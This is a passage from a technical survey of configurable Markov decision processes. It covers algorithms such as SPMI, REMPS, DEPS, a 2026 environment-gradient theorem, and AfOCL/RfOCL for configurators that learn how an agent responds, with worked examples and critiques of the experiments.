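The method can be slow when rewards are rare, as in the version of T2 with adjustable boost. For thousands of iterations the driver almost never reached the finish, so all the advantages were close to zero and the steps were tiny. The return rose quickly once the driver began to finish consistently. SPMI got through the slow phase sooner than the other methods, but all of them ended with the same car configuration.

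These experiments compare variants of one algorithm on small problems with exactly known dynamics. The runs always started from the same rather neutral point, a random policy and a uniform or conservative environment. A different starting point could change the ranking of the variants.

### Other ways to calculate the best pair

One could also search over configurations with a general-purpose optimiser, such as a genetic algorithm, and use a standard learning algorithm to find the best policy for each one. Metelli and colleagues did not test this approach against SPMI, but they argue that it ignores the connection between policy and model and may not be the safest choice.

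Simpler calculations would probably work better for small problems. On T1, the configuration is a single number between 0 and 1, so a team could solve the ordinary MDP at each of 101 evenly spaced settings and keep the best, much as Lu and colleagues do at the lower level of their method. The teaching problems are even easier because the teacher can pick any equation after any assignment. A team can treat the equation as a second action and find the joint optimum of 2-1-1-2 by working backwards through the ten turns, instead of running 16,234 iterations.

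Trying every configuration becomes impractical as the number of adjustable parameters grows. Ten parameters with ten possible values each give ten billion configurations. Silva and colleagues prove that solving a Conf-MDP is NP-hard even when changing the environment carries no penalty, so no polynomial-time algorithm can solve every case unless P = NP. They do this by converting 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, into a configuration problem. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether a list of clauses can all be true together, where each clause offers three alternatives such as "x is true" or "y is false".

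In the translated problem, each clause becomes a chain of three states, one per alternative. At each state the agent either reaches the goal or moves on, and after three failures it receives a penalty. The probability of reaching the goal is a configurable number ε for "x is true" and 1 − ε for "x is false", with the same ε wherever x occurs. The agent is certain to avoid the penalty only if every chain contains a state where success is certain, and the settings that achieve this correspond to a solution of the logic problem. The agent has only one action, so the difficulty lies entirely in choosing the configuration. This choice is hard because one setting affects several states at once, as with a wing but not with the unrestricted teacher.

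Silva and colleagues also analyse a gradient method for cases with many parameters. It solves the MDP for the current configuration, holds the optimal policy fixed, and calculates how the return would change with each configurable parameter. Holding the policy fixed is usually legitimate because the same policy normally remains optimal after a very small change in the environment. For a transition model P_ω, the slope is

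∇J(ω) = 1/(1−γ) · Σ d(s) π(a|s) ∇P_ω(s'|s,a) U(s,a,s')

where the sum runs over all states, actions and next states. Metelli and colleagues derived the same expression in 2018, though without the factor 1/(1−γ), which Metelli's dissertation restores. The expected model advantage is this slope in the direction of the target model, apart from that factor. SPMI and the gradient method therefore use the same kind of local information. SPMI adds a step size with a guarantee, while the gradient method can work directly with physical dials and does not need a set of vertex models.

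The gradient method and SPMI behave differently in the example of the robot and the door. While the door is less than about 0.3 open, the slope of the optimal return is zero, so the gradient method does not open the door further. SPMI does not fully solve the MDP at each configuration, so if it starts from a random policy, the robot still tries the door sometimes, and opening it further has a positive advantage. That advantage disappears if the policy converges to walking round before SPMI has opened the door far enough.

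## Learning both when the effect of a configuration is unknown

The algorithms in the previous section need the transition probabilities of every configuration. A racing team knows which settings it can change on the car, but it rarely knows how each one affects those probabilities. A fluid-dynamic model of the car may be too slow to run thousands of times. The team then has to learn from experience both how to drive and how to set up the car.

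### The slope of the return

One approach is to estimate how the return changes with each dial, then turn each dial a little in the direction that raises it. The previous section gave the formula for this slope, the P-gradient theorem that Metelli and colleagues proved in 2018. It is the counterpart of the policy gradient theorem, a standard result that many learning algorithms use to improve a policy π_θ with adjustable parameters θ. Written as averages over the transitions the agent experiences, the two slopes are

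∇J(θ) = 1/(1−γ) · E[ ∇log π_θ(a|s) · Q(s,a) ]

∇J(ω) = 1/(1−γ) · E[ ∇log P_ω(s'|s,a) · U(s,a,s') ]

where Q and U are as before. The agent can calculate ∇log π_θ because it knows its own policy. To calculate ∇log P_ω, the configurator has to know how ω affects the odds of each next state, which is exactly what the team does not know.

The A-to-C example shows the difficulty. At ω = 0.25 and without discounting, the first step succeeds with probability 0.7 and the second with probability 0.3, so 21 episodes in 100 earn the reward of 1. A simple estimator multiplies each episode's return by the sum of its ∇log P_ω terms. A successful episode contributes −0.8/0.7 + 0.8/0.3, about 1.52, and a failed one contributes nothing, so the estimated slope is 0.21 × 1.52 = 0.32. Both 0.8s come from the formula for P_ω. A team that had only run episodes at ω = 0.25 would know the 0.7 and the 0.3, but not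 whether raising ω would increase or decrease either of them.

*Learning to Design Games* (2017) derives a gradient for the transition function by swapping the roles of agent and environment. In the swapped problem, the environment's observation is a state and the original agent's action, and its own action is the next state. The expected return is the same in both problems, so ordinary policy learning can improve the environment. The parameters are the transition probabilities themselves, which few configurators can set directly.

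### Random configurations and known equations

A team can do without the derivative if it chooses configurations at random. In a method that Schaff and colleagues published in 2019, the configurator keeps a probability distribution over configurations, draws one, runs the policy in it, and shifts the distribution towards the draws that did well. Suppose a team draws wing angles from a normal distribution with a mean of 15° and a standard deviation of 2°. An angle of 17° returns 7 and an angle of 13° returns 6. The method multiplies each return by the angle's distance from the mean, divides by the variance, and averages: (2 × 7/4 − 2 × 6/4)/2 = 0.25. This gives an estimated rise in return of about 0.25 per degree, without a model of the car. The estimate is noisy, because a high return at 17° could come from a lucky lap rather than a better wing angle.

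At the other extreme, engineers may be able to write down the system's equations. *Jointly Learning Environments and Control Policies with Projected Stochastic Gradient Ascent* (Bolland, Boukas and colleagues, 2020) assumes that the transition function, the reward function and the policy are all known and differentiable. Its algorithm, DEPS, simulates episodes, differentiates the return with respect to the design and the policy, and takes a step in both. If a step moves a parameter outside its permitted range, DEPS moves it back. For example, if the limit on a wing angle were 30°, an angle of 33° would become 30°.

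Bolland and colleagues tested DEPS on the simulated design and control of a mass on a damped spring, a small off-grid power system and a drone. DEPS did at least as well as the method of Schaff and colleagues on all three, and needed fewer iterations. It also beat a procedure that fixed the control policy before searching for the best design. The method of Schaff and colleagues does not use the equations, so the comparison shows how much one can gain from knowing them, but it offers little guidance for problems where they are unknown.

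### The 2026 environment gradient theorem

Srivastava published a gradient in July 2026 that one can estimate without a model. The Environment Parameter Gradient Theorem uses two copies of the configuration. One copy, ω, applies only to the current step, and the other, ω̄, applies to everything afterwards. With c for the cost of a transition, the value of an action becomes

Q(s,a; ω, ω̄) = Σ P_ω(s'|s,a) [ c_ω(s,a,s') + γV_ω̄(s') ], summed over s',

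and the slope of the total cost at ω̄ is

E[ Σ γᵗ ( ∇Q(sₜ,aₜ; ω, ω̄) + ∇log π(aₜ|sₜ,ω) · Q(sₜ,aₜ; ω̄, ω̄) ) ], summed over t.

Both derivatives are taken with respect to ω at ω = ω̄. The first term measures how changing the environment for one step affects the cost. The second is needed because the policy takes the configuration as an input, so changing the configuration also changes the actions.

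In the A-to-C example, with rewards in place of costs and ω̄ = 0.25, state B is worth 0.3. Changing only the step out of A gives a value of (0.9 − 0.8ω) × 0.3, with a slope of −0.24. Changing only the step out of B gives B a value of 0.1 + 0.8ω, with a slope of 0.8. The agent reaches B in 70 per cent of episodes, so the total slope is −0.24 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.32, the same as before.

The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, bounded costs, and transitions and costs that change smoothly with the configuration. The policy must also change smoothly and give every action a positive probability. If neither the costs nor the policy depends on ω, the second term is zero and the first is the 2018 P-gradient with costs in place of rewards. Srivastava does not cite the 2018 theorem and describes the new expression as the first tractable one that can be estimated without a model. The work advances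 on the 2018 theorem by letting the costs and policy depend on ω and, above all, by providing a way to learn the derivative from data.

To learn it, Srivastava trains a neural network, the critic, to predict Q from the state, the action and the current-step configuration. During training, the algorithm adds a small random change to the configuration at every step and observes the resulting cost. The critic's training target is this cost plus the critic's own estimate of later costs under the unchanged configuration. (The algorithm also adds a term that rewards varied actions and fades out during training.) Differentiating the trained critic with respect to its configuration input gives the missing slope.

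Estimating the slope from small changes takes a lot of data because their effects are small. At B, configurations of 0.24 and 0.26 succeed with probabilities 0.292 and 0.308. The expected difference reaches twice its standard error only after about 6,600 attempts at each configuration. Larger changes would be easier to detect, but they would average the slope over a wider range of configurations.

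Many real systems also cannot be reconfigured at every step. A mechanic, for example, cannot adjust a car's wing in the middle of a bend. The method might not need such frequent changes, though. Each training target covers one transition and takes later costs from the critic, so it would remain valid if the changed configuration were kept for a whole episode. The critic would then be trained on fewer configurations for the same amount of data. Srivastava did not test this variant and left physical systems, with their costs and safety limits, to future work.

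The experiment used the network of airborne relays described earlier. Messages from 271 fixed users travel through five relays to one destination, and the configuration is the relays' ten coordinates. Each hop carries a penalty of the squared distance plus 0.2. A message takes the recommended hop with a fixed probability, called the reliability, and otherwise goes to another node, usually a nearby one. Srivastava tried reliabilities of 1, 0.95, 0.9 and 0.85, with six starting positions for each.

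On average, the new method's final cost was within 1 per cent of that found by a benchmark with full knowledge of the network, and 3.4 per cent lower than that of a method like the one by Schaff and colleagues. At a reliability of 0.95, the new method's cost was 14.81, compared with 14.74 for the benchmark and 15.30 for the Schaff-like method. At 0.9, the new method averaged 15.71, slightly better than the benchmark's 15.74. This is possible because the benchmark also follows a gradient and can stop at a local optimum. The results therefore show that not knowing the dynamics made little difference to the final cost here, but they do not show that either method found the best positions.

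The experiment tests the cost part of the theorem more than the transition part. At a reliability of 1, the relay positions affect only the cost of a hop, not where a message goes. Even at 0.85, they influence the destination of only 15 per cent of hops.

### Reweighting what happened

Every method so far improves the return in small steps, so it can get stuck at a local optimum, as the cautious driver in the low-speed car did. Relative Entropy Model Policy Search (REMPS), which Metelli and colleagues presented in 2019, can take larger steps that change policy and configuration together. Unlike SPMI, the algorithm for known dynamics, it works with continuous states and actions and can use dynamics fitted to data. Metelli notes that the configurator still has to know which parameters it can change.

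REMPS starts each iteration by running the current policy in the current configuration and recording transitions (s, a, s') with their rewards. Let d be the distribution of these transitions. The optimisation phase looks for a new distribution d' with the highest average reward, subject to a limit κ on how far it may depart from d. The measure of departure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or relative entropy:

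D(d'‖d) = Σ d' log(d'/d) ≤ κ.

The solution multiplies the frequency of each transition by exp(r/η) and rescales the results to add up to 1. The number η is the value that minimises ηκ + η log E[exp(r/η)]. Standard software can find it easily.

Suppose the rewards 0, 1 and 2 are equally frequent and η = 1. The multipliers are 1, 2.72 and 7.39, which add up to 11.11, so the new frequencies are about 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. The average reward rises from 1 to 1.58, and the divergence is about 0.27. Other limits give the following results:

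| Limit κ | η | New frequencies of rewards 0, 1 and 2 | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 58 | 0.328, 0.333, 0.339 | 1.01 |
| 0.01 | 5.7 | 0.28, 0.33, 0.39 | 1.12 |
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 0.17, 0.30, 0.53 | 1.36 |
| 0.27 | 1 | 0.09, 0.24, 0.67 | 1.58 |
| 10 | approaches 0 | 0, 0, 1 | 2 |

κ has no effect in the last row because even putting all the weight on the highest reward gives a divergence of only about 1.1.

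### Finding a policy and a configuration that exist

The new distribution may be one that no driver and car can produce, so the projection phase searches for the available policy and configuration that come closest to producing it. It does this by weighted maximum likelihood, choosing the parameters that make the recorded transitions most probable when each transition is weighted in proportion to exp(r/η).

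For example, suppose the three equally frequent transitions began at the same bend. The driver braked early in those that earned 0 and 1, and late in the one that earned 2. Late braking then has a weight of 0.67, so the projected policy brakes late 67 per cent of the time. If the driver can brake late at most half the time, the closest available policy brakes late 50 per cent of the time. The projection chooses the configuration in the same way, by finding the wing angle that makes the well-rewarded next states most probable.

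REMPS offers three projections:

| What the projection matches | Where it is usable |
|---|---|
| The whole distribution of states, actions and next states | Finitely many states and actions |
| The state kernel, with the actions averaged out | Finitely many actions; states may be continuous |
| The policy and the transition model, each separately | Continuous states and actions |

Matching the whole distribution is the most faithful option but usually too hard to compute, because changing the policy or configuration also changes how often the agent visits each state. Metelli and colleagues prove bounds on how much return is lost with the simpler projections, and the bound is loosest for the separate projection.

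The simpler projections have another weakness because the formula for the weights makes each transition's weight depend only on its own reward. REPS, the 2010 policy-learning method that REMPS adapts, takes later rewards into account because it also requires the new distribution to be consistent with the existing dynamics. Metelli and colleagues dropped this requirement because the dynamics can change in a Conf-MDP.

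In 100 episodes of the A-to-C problem at its best setting, ω = 0.5, the first step fails in 50, and 25 of the other 50 go on to reach C. If a reward of 1 doubles a transition's weight, the 25 arrivals in C count as 50. Raising ω makes failure at A and success at B more likely, and these outcomes have a total weight of 100, against 75 for the opposite outcomes. The projection therefore raises ω to 0.59, which gives them a probability of 100/175, or 0.57. The return per episode falls from 0.25 to 0.245. Further updates continue in the same direction until ω reaches 1, where the return is 0.09. Matching the whole distribution prevents this drift because it also takes into account how often the agent reaches B. The published tests of REMPS were unlikely to expose the problem because most steps in them bring a reward.

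### Fitting the dynamics

The projection needs P_ω to judge how probable a transition would be under another configuration. If nobody knows P_ω, REMPS uses a fitted model P̂, chosen to maximise the average of

log P̂(s'|s,a,ω)

over recorded transitions. The configuration ω is an input, so the recordings must include several configurations. A thousand laps with the same wing angle teach the model nothing about the wing. Counting transitions separately for each configuration, as Lu and colleagues do, is practical only when there are few configurations, whereas a neural network can use what it learns at 10° and 20° to predict what happens at 15°. That prediction may be wrong, and REMPS does not check it before choosing the new setting.

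Metelli and colleagues also bound the error of one REMPS iteration, which is the gap between the return of the ideal distribution d' and that of the policy and configuration the algorithm finds from N samples. Part of this gap remains however much data there is, because the available policies and configurations may be unable to reproduce d'. The rest shrinks at best roughly as the fourth root of 1/N, so halving it takes about 16 times as much data. The bound does not cover a sequence of iterations or the error in a fitted model.

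### The chain

The chain domain has two states and two actions, forward and backward. A successful forward action takes the agent to the second state, and a successful backward action takes it to the first. When an action fails, the other one happens instead. The configurator sets the probability of failure, ω. The agent must choose forward with the same probability, θ, in both states. *Reinforcement Learning in Configurable Environments* (Ghelfi, 2018), a master's thesis by a co-author of REMPS, lists the rewards, the highest of which is 10, for a successful forward action in the second state.

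The best pair is θ = 1 and ω = 0, an agent that always goes forward in an environment where actions never fail. There is also a lower peak at θ = 0 and ω = 1, where the agent always chooses backward and always fails, and so goes forward anyway. The experiment starts near this lower peak. With θ = 0.2 and ω = 0.8, an agent in the first state reaches the second with probability 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.68. Making actions reliable without changing the policy reduces this to 0.2, and so does always choosing forward without changing the configuration. Metelli and colleagues designed the problem so that the way to the best pair passes through configurations that worsen the current policy's return. (Whether a temporary loss is acceptable on real equipment is a question of safety, for a later section.)

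Over 20 runs, REMPS reached the best pair with κ = 0.01 and κ = 0.1. The transitions with a reward of 10 are those in which the agent went forward and the action succeeded, so giving them more weight raises θ and lowers ω in the same step. A large enough step crosses the low region between the peaks. With κ = 0.0001, the steps were too small and REMPS stayed at the lower peak.

It also failed with κ = 10, which Metelli and colleagues attribute to uncertain estimates. Ghelfi's setup had 20,000 samples, and even putting all the weight on one of them would give a divergence of log 20,000, or about 9.9, so a limit of 10 has no effect. Ghelfi also found that the return after projection was lower than the return expected after optimisation, because the available policies and configurations could not reproduce the new distribution.

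The baseline was G(PO)MDP, a policy gradient method that the researchers extended to adjust ω as well. It moved slowly towards the lower peak. Both methods knew the exact dynamics, so the comparison tests only how they search. When Ghelfi started the methods from random positions, G(PO)MDP went to one peak or the other depending on where it began, while REMPS consistently moved towards the higher one. Running G(PO)MDP from several starting points and keeping the best result might therefore also find the higher peak.

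Ghelfi also ran SPMI on the chain. It too reached the best pair, but it took thousands of iterations, while REMPS took about ten. These counts aren't directly comparable, because each SPMI iteration is a calculation with known dynamics, while each REMPS iteration uses a new batch of samples. SPMI never accepts a lower return, so a sequence of improvements led to the best pair, at least from SPMI's starting point.

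### Cartpole with exact and fitted dynamics

In Cartpole, the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. Metelli and colleagues made the force of the push configurable, from 0 to 30, starting at 8. The reward at each step, according to Ghelfi, is

10 − ω²/20 − 20(1 − cos φ),

where ω is the force and φ is the angle of the pole. A force of 8 costs 3.2 per step and a force of 4 costs only 0.8, so the best force is the smallest that keeps the pole up.

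With exact dynamics, REMPS and G(PO)MDP performed similarly over 20 runs. G(PO)MDP reached a good return sooner but varied more between runs. REMPS had no clear advantage on this smoother problem when the dynamics were known, which limits what one can conclude from the chain experiment.

The researchers then replaced the exact dynamics with a neural network that predicts the next state from the current state, the action and the force. They trained it once, before learning began, on data from a random policy. REMPS now did much better than G(PO)MDP, whose return fluctuated widely. The limit κ, set to 0.001 here, keeps each update close to the recorded behaviour, so an error in the model can do less damage in one iteration.

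The two projections gave similar results with exact dynamics, but with the fitted model, matching the state kernel worked better than matching policy and dynamics separately. Separate matching relied more heavily on the inaccurate model, so it moved towards a worse force.

Comparing the two versions of the experiment does not show precisely how much is lost by not knowing a configuration's effect, because Ghelfi's settings list 100,000 samples for the exact case and 50,000 for the fitted one. The amount of data is a larger practical concern. If each of the 2,000 iterations collected a new batch, as the algorithm specifies, the exact case used 200 million time steps. Few people could run a real cart for that long, and the initial network training needs further data.

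### TORCS with a pretrained driver

The largest test used the racing simulator TORCS. The agent observes 29 numbers, including the car's speed, its angle to the track and 19 distance readings, and controls the steering and a combined accelerator and brake. In Ghelfi's version of the task, the reward is the car's speed along the track, with a penalty of 1,000 for leaving the track, driving backwards or making too little progress. The configuration consists of the two wing angles and the brake balance.

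Metelli and colleagues first trained the driver to imitate an existing driving program, or bot. They also ran the bot with different car settings to collect data for the model of the dynamics. They compared REMPS with the bot and with REPS, which improved the driving but left the car at its initial settings. Over ten runs, REMPS achieved a higher average reward and shorter laps than both, and improved faster than REPS.

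The comparison with REPS shows that configuring the car helped, given the initial settings. Worse initial settings would make the gain larger, so the size of the improvement depends as much on the starting car as on the algorithm. The comparison with the bot shows that the learned driver was better than the one it had imitated, but the bot could not tune its car either. Neither comparison tests whether REMPS is a good way to choose the car's three settings. That would require a baseline that also configures the car, such as the gradient method from the other two experiments or REPS run at a few dozen randomly chosen settings.

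The published graphs for TORCS show 80 per cent confidence intervals, whereas those for the chain and Cartpole show 95 per cent. With ten runs, 95 per cent intervals would be about 1.6 times as wide, so comparing the graphs directly understates the uncertainty in the TORCS results.

An earlier version of the experiment, in Ghelfi's thesis, started from a random driver and fitted the dynamics model to random driving, with no data from competent driving. REMPS again did better than REPS, although Ghelfi points out that the car's settings have only a limited effect when the driving is random. Ghelfi suggests refitting the model as the driver improves. The 2019 version partly solved this problem by using the bot's driving, but a driver who becomes faster than the bot will again reach speeds for which there is little data.

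### After REMPS

Metelli and colleagues have released the REMPS code, but no independent group appears to have published a replication. Later work has developed other methods without comparing them with REMPS. Bolland and colleagues compared DEPS with Schaff and colleagues' method, and Srivastava chose a similar baseline. No published result therefore shows whether Srivastava's critic would escape the lower peak in the chain, or whether REMPS could place the relays. The critic follows a local slope, so from the same starting point it would probably get stuck as G(PO)MDP did. The relay problem would be a useful test for REMPS because moving a relay directly changes the cost of a hop. REMPS weights all transitions recorded in one configuration based on their observed rewards, so it has no direct way to account for the lower cost the same hop would have with the relay elsewhere.

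## When the configurator and the agent want different things

SPMI and REMPS, the algorithms of the last two sections, maximise one return that the agent and the configurator share. In a supermarket, the owner (the configurator) and the customers (the agents) have different returns. If the owner moves the milk to the back of the shop, customers walk past more products and the owner earns more, but customers who wanted a short visit are worse off.

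Ramponi and colleagues therefore give the model two reward functions. Their non-cooperative Conf-MDP is the tuple

(S, A, 𝒫, μ, r_c, r_o, H)

where r_c is the configurator's reward and r_o the agent's (the o stands for "opponent"). The horizon H is the number of steps in an episode and replaces the discount factor. Both rewards depend only on the state and lie between 0 and 1. Every pair of configuration P and policy π now has two expected returns, V_c(P, π) for the configurator and V_o(P, π) for the agent. In the shop, r_c might be 1 whenever the customer passes a product, while r_o rewards the customer for finding what they came for and leaving. The two functions need not conflict everywhere. A teacher and a student who merely disagree about which exercises are worthwhile also fit the definition.

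### Committing first

The owner arranges the shelves before the customer arrives, and the customer then takes the best route through the shop as it is. The owner should therefore choose

P\* ∈ arg max V_c(P, β(P)), where β(P) ∈ arg max V_o(P, π) over all π in Π.

Here β(P) is the agent's best response to P. The resulting pair is a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the configurator leads by committing to a configuration and the agent follows.

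Ramponi and colleagues illustrate the conflict with a three-by-three grid. The agent starts in the middle of the left side and wants to reach an exit in the middle of the right side in as few steps as possible. An obstacle in the central cell blocks the move towards the exit with probability p. The configurator sets p and receives a reward of 1 for every step the agent spends in the central cell.

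Without a time limit or failed moves, the problem can be solved exactly. An agent in the central cell needs 1/(1−p) steps on average to get past the obstacle, or 3 steps to walk round it. It keeps trying to get past the obstacle as long as 1/(1−p) is at most 3, so p is at most 2/3.

| p | Average steps to pass the obstacle | Agent's best response | Steps in the central cell | Agent's whole trip |
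|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Go through | 1 | 2 |
| 1/2 | 2 | Go through | 2 | 3 |
| 2/3 | 3 | Either | 3 if it goes through | 4 |
| 0.9 | 10 | Walk round | 0 or 1 | 4 |
| 1 | Never passes | Walk round | 0 or 1 | 4 |

(An agent that walks round can follow the edge of the grid or enter the central cell and leave it sideways. Both routes take four steps.)

The configurator's best setting is p = 2/3, which keeps the agent in the central cell for three steps on average and lengthens its trip from two steps to four. The trip cannot take longer, because the agent can always go round. A configurator who forgot that the agent would respond might set p = 1 to trap it, but the agent would then spend at most one step in the central cell. A shop with a competitor next door is in a similar position, since its customers will leave if it inconveniences them too much.

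### Ties

At p = 2/3 the agent does equally well either way, but the configurator gets three steps from one choice and at most one from the other. The definition therefore needs a rule for ties. In a strong Stackelberg equilibrium the agent breaks ties in the configurator's favour, and in a weak one it breaks them against the configurator. (Metelli describes the weak rule as breaking ties in the agent's favour, but the agent has nothing to gain from a tie, so the wording of Ramponi and colleagues is clearer.)

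If p can take any value, the rule hardly matters, because at p = 0.66 the agent strictly prefers to go through and the configurator still gets 2.94 steps. The rule matters more if the obstacle has only a few settings, such as the ten multiples of 1/9 from 0 to 1. Under the strong rule, the best setting is then 6/9, which gives three steps in the central cell. Under the weak rule, the agent walks round at 6/9, so the best setting is 5/9, which gives 2.25 steps.

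Ramponi and colleagues use the strong rule but state that their results hold for any deterministic rule. In *A General Approach to Environment Design with One Agent* (2009), Zhang, Chen and Parkes instead assumed the worst case for the configurator, which is safer if nobody knows how the agent will choose.

### When the agent knows about the configurator

The Stackelberg solution suits an agent that takes its environment as given. For an agent that knows about the configurator, Metelli proposes treating the two as if they chose simultaneously. The solution is then a Nash equilibrium, a pair from which neither side would want to depart alone:

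π\* ∈ arg max V_o(P\*, π) and P\* ∈ arg max V_c(P, π\*).

In the grid, an obstacle at p = 2/3 and an agent that goes through do not form a Nash equilibrium. If the agent keeps trying to go through, the configurator would prefer p = 1, which holds the agent in the central cell indefinitely. But at p = 1 the agent would rather walk round. So in every Nash equilibrium, the agent never tries the obstacle and the configurator gets at most one step. Being able to commit to 2/3 gains the configurator at least two steps without lengthening the agent's trip, which takes four steps in both solutions.

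But the game can remain sequential even when the agent knows about the configurator. A customer who knows why the milk is at the back still sees the shelves before choosing a route. On a single visit, the customer can do no better than choose the best route for that arrangement, so the Stackelberg solution still applies. The customer's knowledge becomes useful over many visits, when today's route can influence tomorrow's arrangement.

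The order of moves also matters when the two reward functions are exact opposites. Ramponi and colleagues say that the equilibrium then corresponds to a robust policy. In the table of drivers and cars, a hostile team that must prepare the car first would choose the low-speed one. A driver who sees this choice can earn 6, instead of the 4 that cautious driving guarantees in an unknown car. The order stops mattering if both sides may choose at random.

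### Learning how the agent responds

In the learning problem that Ramponi and colleagues study, the configurator has a list of M configurations and knows the transition model of each. It also knows its own reward but not the agent's. It chooses a configuration for each of K episodes and watches the agent play its best response. The aim is to keep the expected regret low:

Regret(K) = Σₖ [ V\* − V_c(Pₖ, β(Pₖ)) ]

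Here V\* is the configurator's return from its best configuration and Pₖ is the configuration it chose in episode k.

A configurator could treat this as a multi-armed bandit, the problem of choosing repeatedly among slot machines with unknown payouts. UCB1, a standard bandit algorithm, gives each configuration the score

average return so far + H · √(2 log k / N)

where N is the number of times it has tried that configuration, and then picks the highest score. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty. It shrinks with every trial, but log k keeps growing, so UCB1 goes back to poor configurations for ever, at longer and longer intervals. Its regret grows with the logarithm of the number of episodes.

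Action-feedback Optimistic Configuration Learning (AfOCL) uses the states and actions that the configurator observes. For each configuration, state and time step, it keeps a set of plausible actions. At first every action is plausible. Once the configurator has seen the agent act there, only the observed action remains. AfOCL then calculates the highest return the configurator could hope for, working backwards from the last step:

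Ṽ(s, h) = r_c(s) + max over plausible a of Σ P(s'|s,a) Ṽ(s', h+1), summed over s'.

It caps this estimate at the UCB1 score and plays the configuration with the highest result.

In the grid, AfOCL initially makes the optimistic assumption that at p = 1 the agent will stand at the obstacle for the whole episode, so it tries that setting early. The agent walks along the edge instead. Because no moves fail, this one episode reduces the estimate for p = 1 to zero, and AfOCL never chooses it again. UCB1 would record a return of zero but try p = 1 again later, because a single return could be low by chance.

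(The printed algorithm counts visits without distinguishing between configurations. An implementation needs a separate count for each, as the accompanying text makes clear, because the agent may act differently in each one.)

### Why the regret stops growing

Suppose configuration i returns Δ less than the best one. UCB1 has to average noisy returns to detect the difference, which takes a number of trials proportional to log K/Δ². AfOCL needs to see each relevant action only once. States that the agent often visits soon reveal their actions, and states that it seldom visits have little effect on the return. The number of trials is therefore at most proportional to 1/Δ, and each trial costs Δ, so the total cost depends on neither Δ nor K. Ramponi and colleagues prove that the regret is at most of the order of

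M H³ S² ρ

with S the number of states. The factor ρ is 1 if the agent never randomises and at most SH if it does.

AfOCL records only the first action it observes, so an agent that randomises could mislead it. The strong tie-breaking rule prevents this. If the agent mixes two actions, both must be optimal for it, and if it breaks ties in the configurator's favour, both must also be equally good for the configurator, so either one gives the right estimate. An agent that switches between tied policies from one episode to the next could still mislead AfOCL, unless all of those policies reach the same states.

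Reward-feedback Optimistic Configuration Learning (RfOCL) also observes a noisy version of the agent's reward. The reward function is the same in every configuration, so what the configurator learns in one arrangement of the shop helps it predict behaviour in the others. RfOCL keeps a confidence interval for the agent's reward in each state, which narrows as the state is visited more often. From these intervals it calculates the lowest and highest value each action could have for the agent. If going through the obstacle is worth between 2 and 4 and walking round is worth between 5 and 6, the agent will not go through. RfOCL can rule out actions in this way even in a configuration it has never tried.

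With this extra information, RfOCL has a second regret bound that does not depend on the number of configurations. This bound requires the agent's best response to visit every state with at least a minimum probability ε in every configuration, because the configurator can't learn from states the agent never visits. A store, for example, can't learn whether customers want a product they never pass.

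The constants in both bounds are very large. For the grid with ten configurations and ten steps per episode, M H³ S² is 810,000, but regret over 2,000 episodes cannot exceed 20,000. RfOCL's bound is no tighter. Even if ε is 0.1 and the agent's best action is always better than the next by a full unit of reward, mistakes are guaranteed to end only after several million episodes. The theorems show that regret eventually stops growing, but only the experiments can show whether this happens fast enough to be useful.

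### The experiments

Ramponi and colleagues compared the two algorithms with UCB1 in three simulated environments. The horizon was ten steps, except in the market environment, where it was 15. They ran each experiment 50 times.

| Environment | Configurations | Episodes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, agent randomises | 10 and 30 | 2,000 and 4,000 | RfOCL stopped choosing worse settings within 500 episodes |
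| Grid, agent does not randomise | 10, 30, 100 and 200 | 5,000 | RfOCL's regret levelled off every time; AfOCL's did not with more than 100 settings |
| Grid, some states never visited | 3 | About 1,000 | AfOCL and RfOCL were similar, and better than UCB1 |
| Student-Teacher | 40, 60 and 100 | At least 4,000 | Both beat UCB1; RfOCL's lead over AfOCL grew with the number of configurations |
| Market | 10 | About 20,000 | Both beat UCB1 and were similar to each other |

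*Non-Cooperative Configurable Markov Decision Processes* (Concetti, 2020), the master's thesis behind the paper, reports another version of the grid experiment, with 3,000 episodes. AfOCL took about 2,000 episodes to settle with ten configurations and 3,000 with thirty, while RfOCL took fewer than 500 in both cases.

In the Student-Teacher environment, the student decides whether to answer each exercise. If the student answers, the teacher's configuration determines the probabilities of the next exercise. If the student skips it, an easier exercise follows with probability 0.7. Concetti gives the student the teacher's difficulty ratings in a shuffled order, so the student and teacher disagree about which exercises are worth most. The market environment is a four-by-four grid with three products, one of which the customer wants. The configurator chooses from ten randomly generated transition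 models rather than moving shelves, but Ramponi and colleagues regard this as equivalent to rearranging the shop.

UCB1 is a weak baseline in these tests. With H = 10 and k = 2,000, it has to try a single configuration about 1,500 times before its exploration bonus falls to one step. If it divides 2,000 episodes equally among ten configurations, each still has a bonus of about 2.8 steps, nearly as large as the difference between the best and worst configurations in the simplified grid. The researchers also tested a tuned version, and its regret kept growing logarithmically too. UCB1 also works without any transition model, whereas AfOCL and RfOCL need an exact one for every configuration. The results therefore combine the benefits of observing the agent's actions and already knowing the environment.

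The simulated agents played a best response from the start, whereas trying 30 settings on real customers could mean waiting 30 times for them to adapt. The algorithms also assign no cost to changing the configuration, as Ramponi and colleagues acknowledge. A further problem for RfOCL is that a shop can see where people go but not how much they enjoy it. Concetti suggests inferring the reward from behaviour (inverse reinforcement learning), but several reward functions can explain the same behaviour, and RfOCL would need a reliable interval for the reward rather than a single guess.

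### An agent that misleads the configurator

Concetti warns that an agent aware of the configurator could deliberately play badly to obtain a better environment. AfOCL is especially vulnerable because it never revises its record of an action it has observed.

Suppose the agent in the simplified grid, which has ten settings, walks along the edge the first time it meets each setting above zero. AfOCL infers that none of those settings keeps the agent in the central cell, and settles on p = 0. The deception adds about seven steps in total: 1.9 at p = 1/9, fewer at each of the next four settings, and none from 6/9 upwards, where walking round is optimal anyway. Once AfOCL has settled on p = 0, each trip takes two steps instead of four, so the agent makes up the extra steps within four trips.

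An agent would find it harder to mislead UCB1, which keeps retrying the settings it has rejected, because the agent would have to keep up the pretence. An engineer who expects informed agents could copy this by occasionally discarding AfOCL's records and observing again, but regret would then no longer level off.

### Policy teaching and environment design

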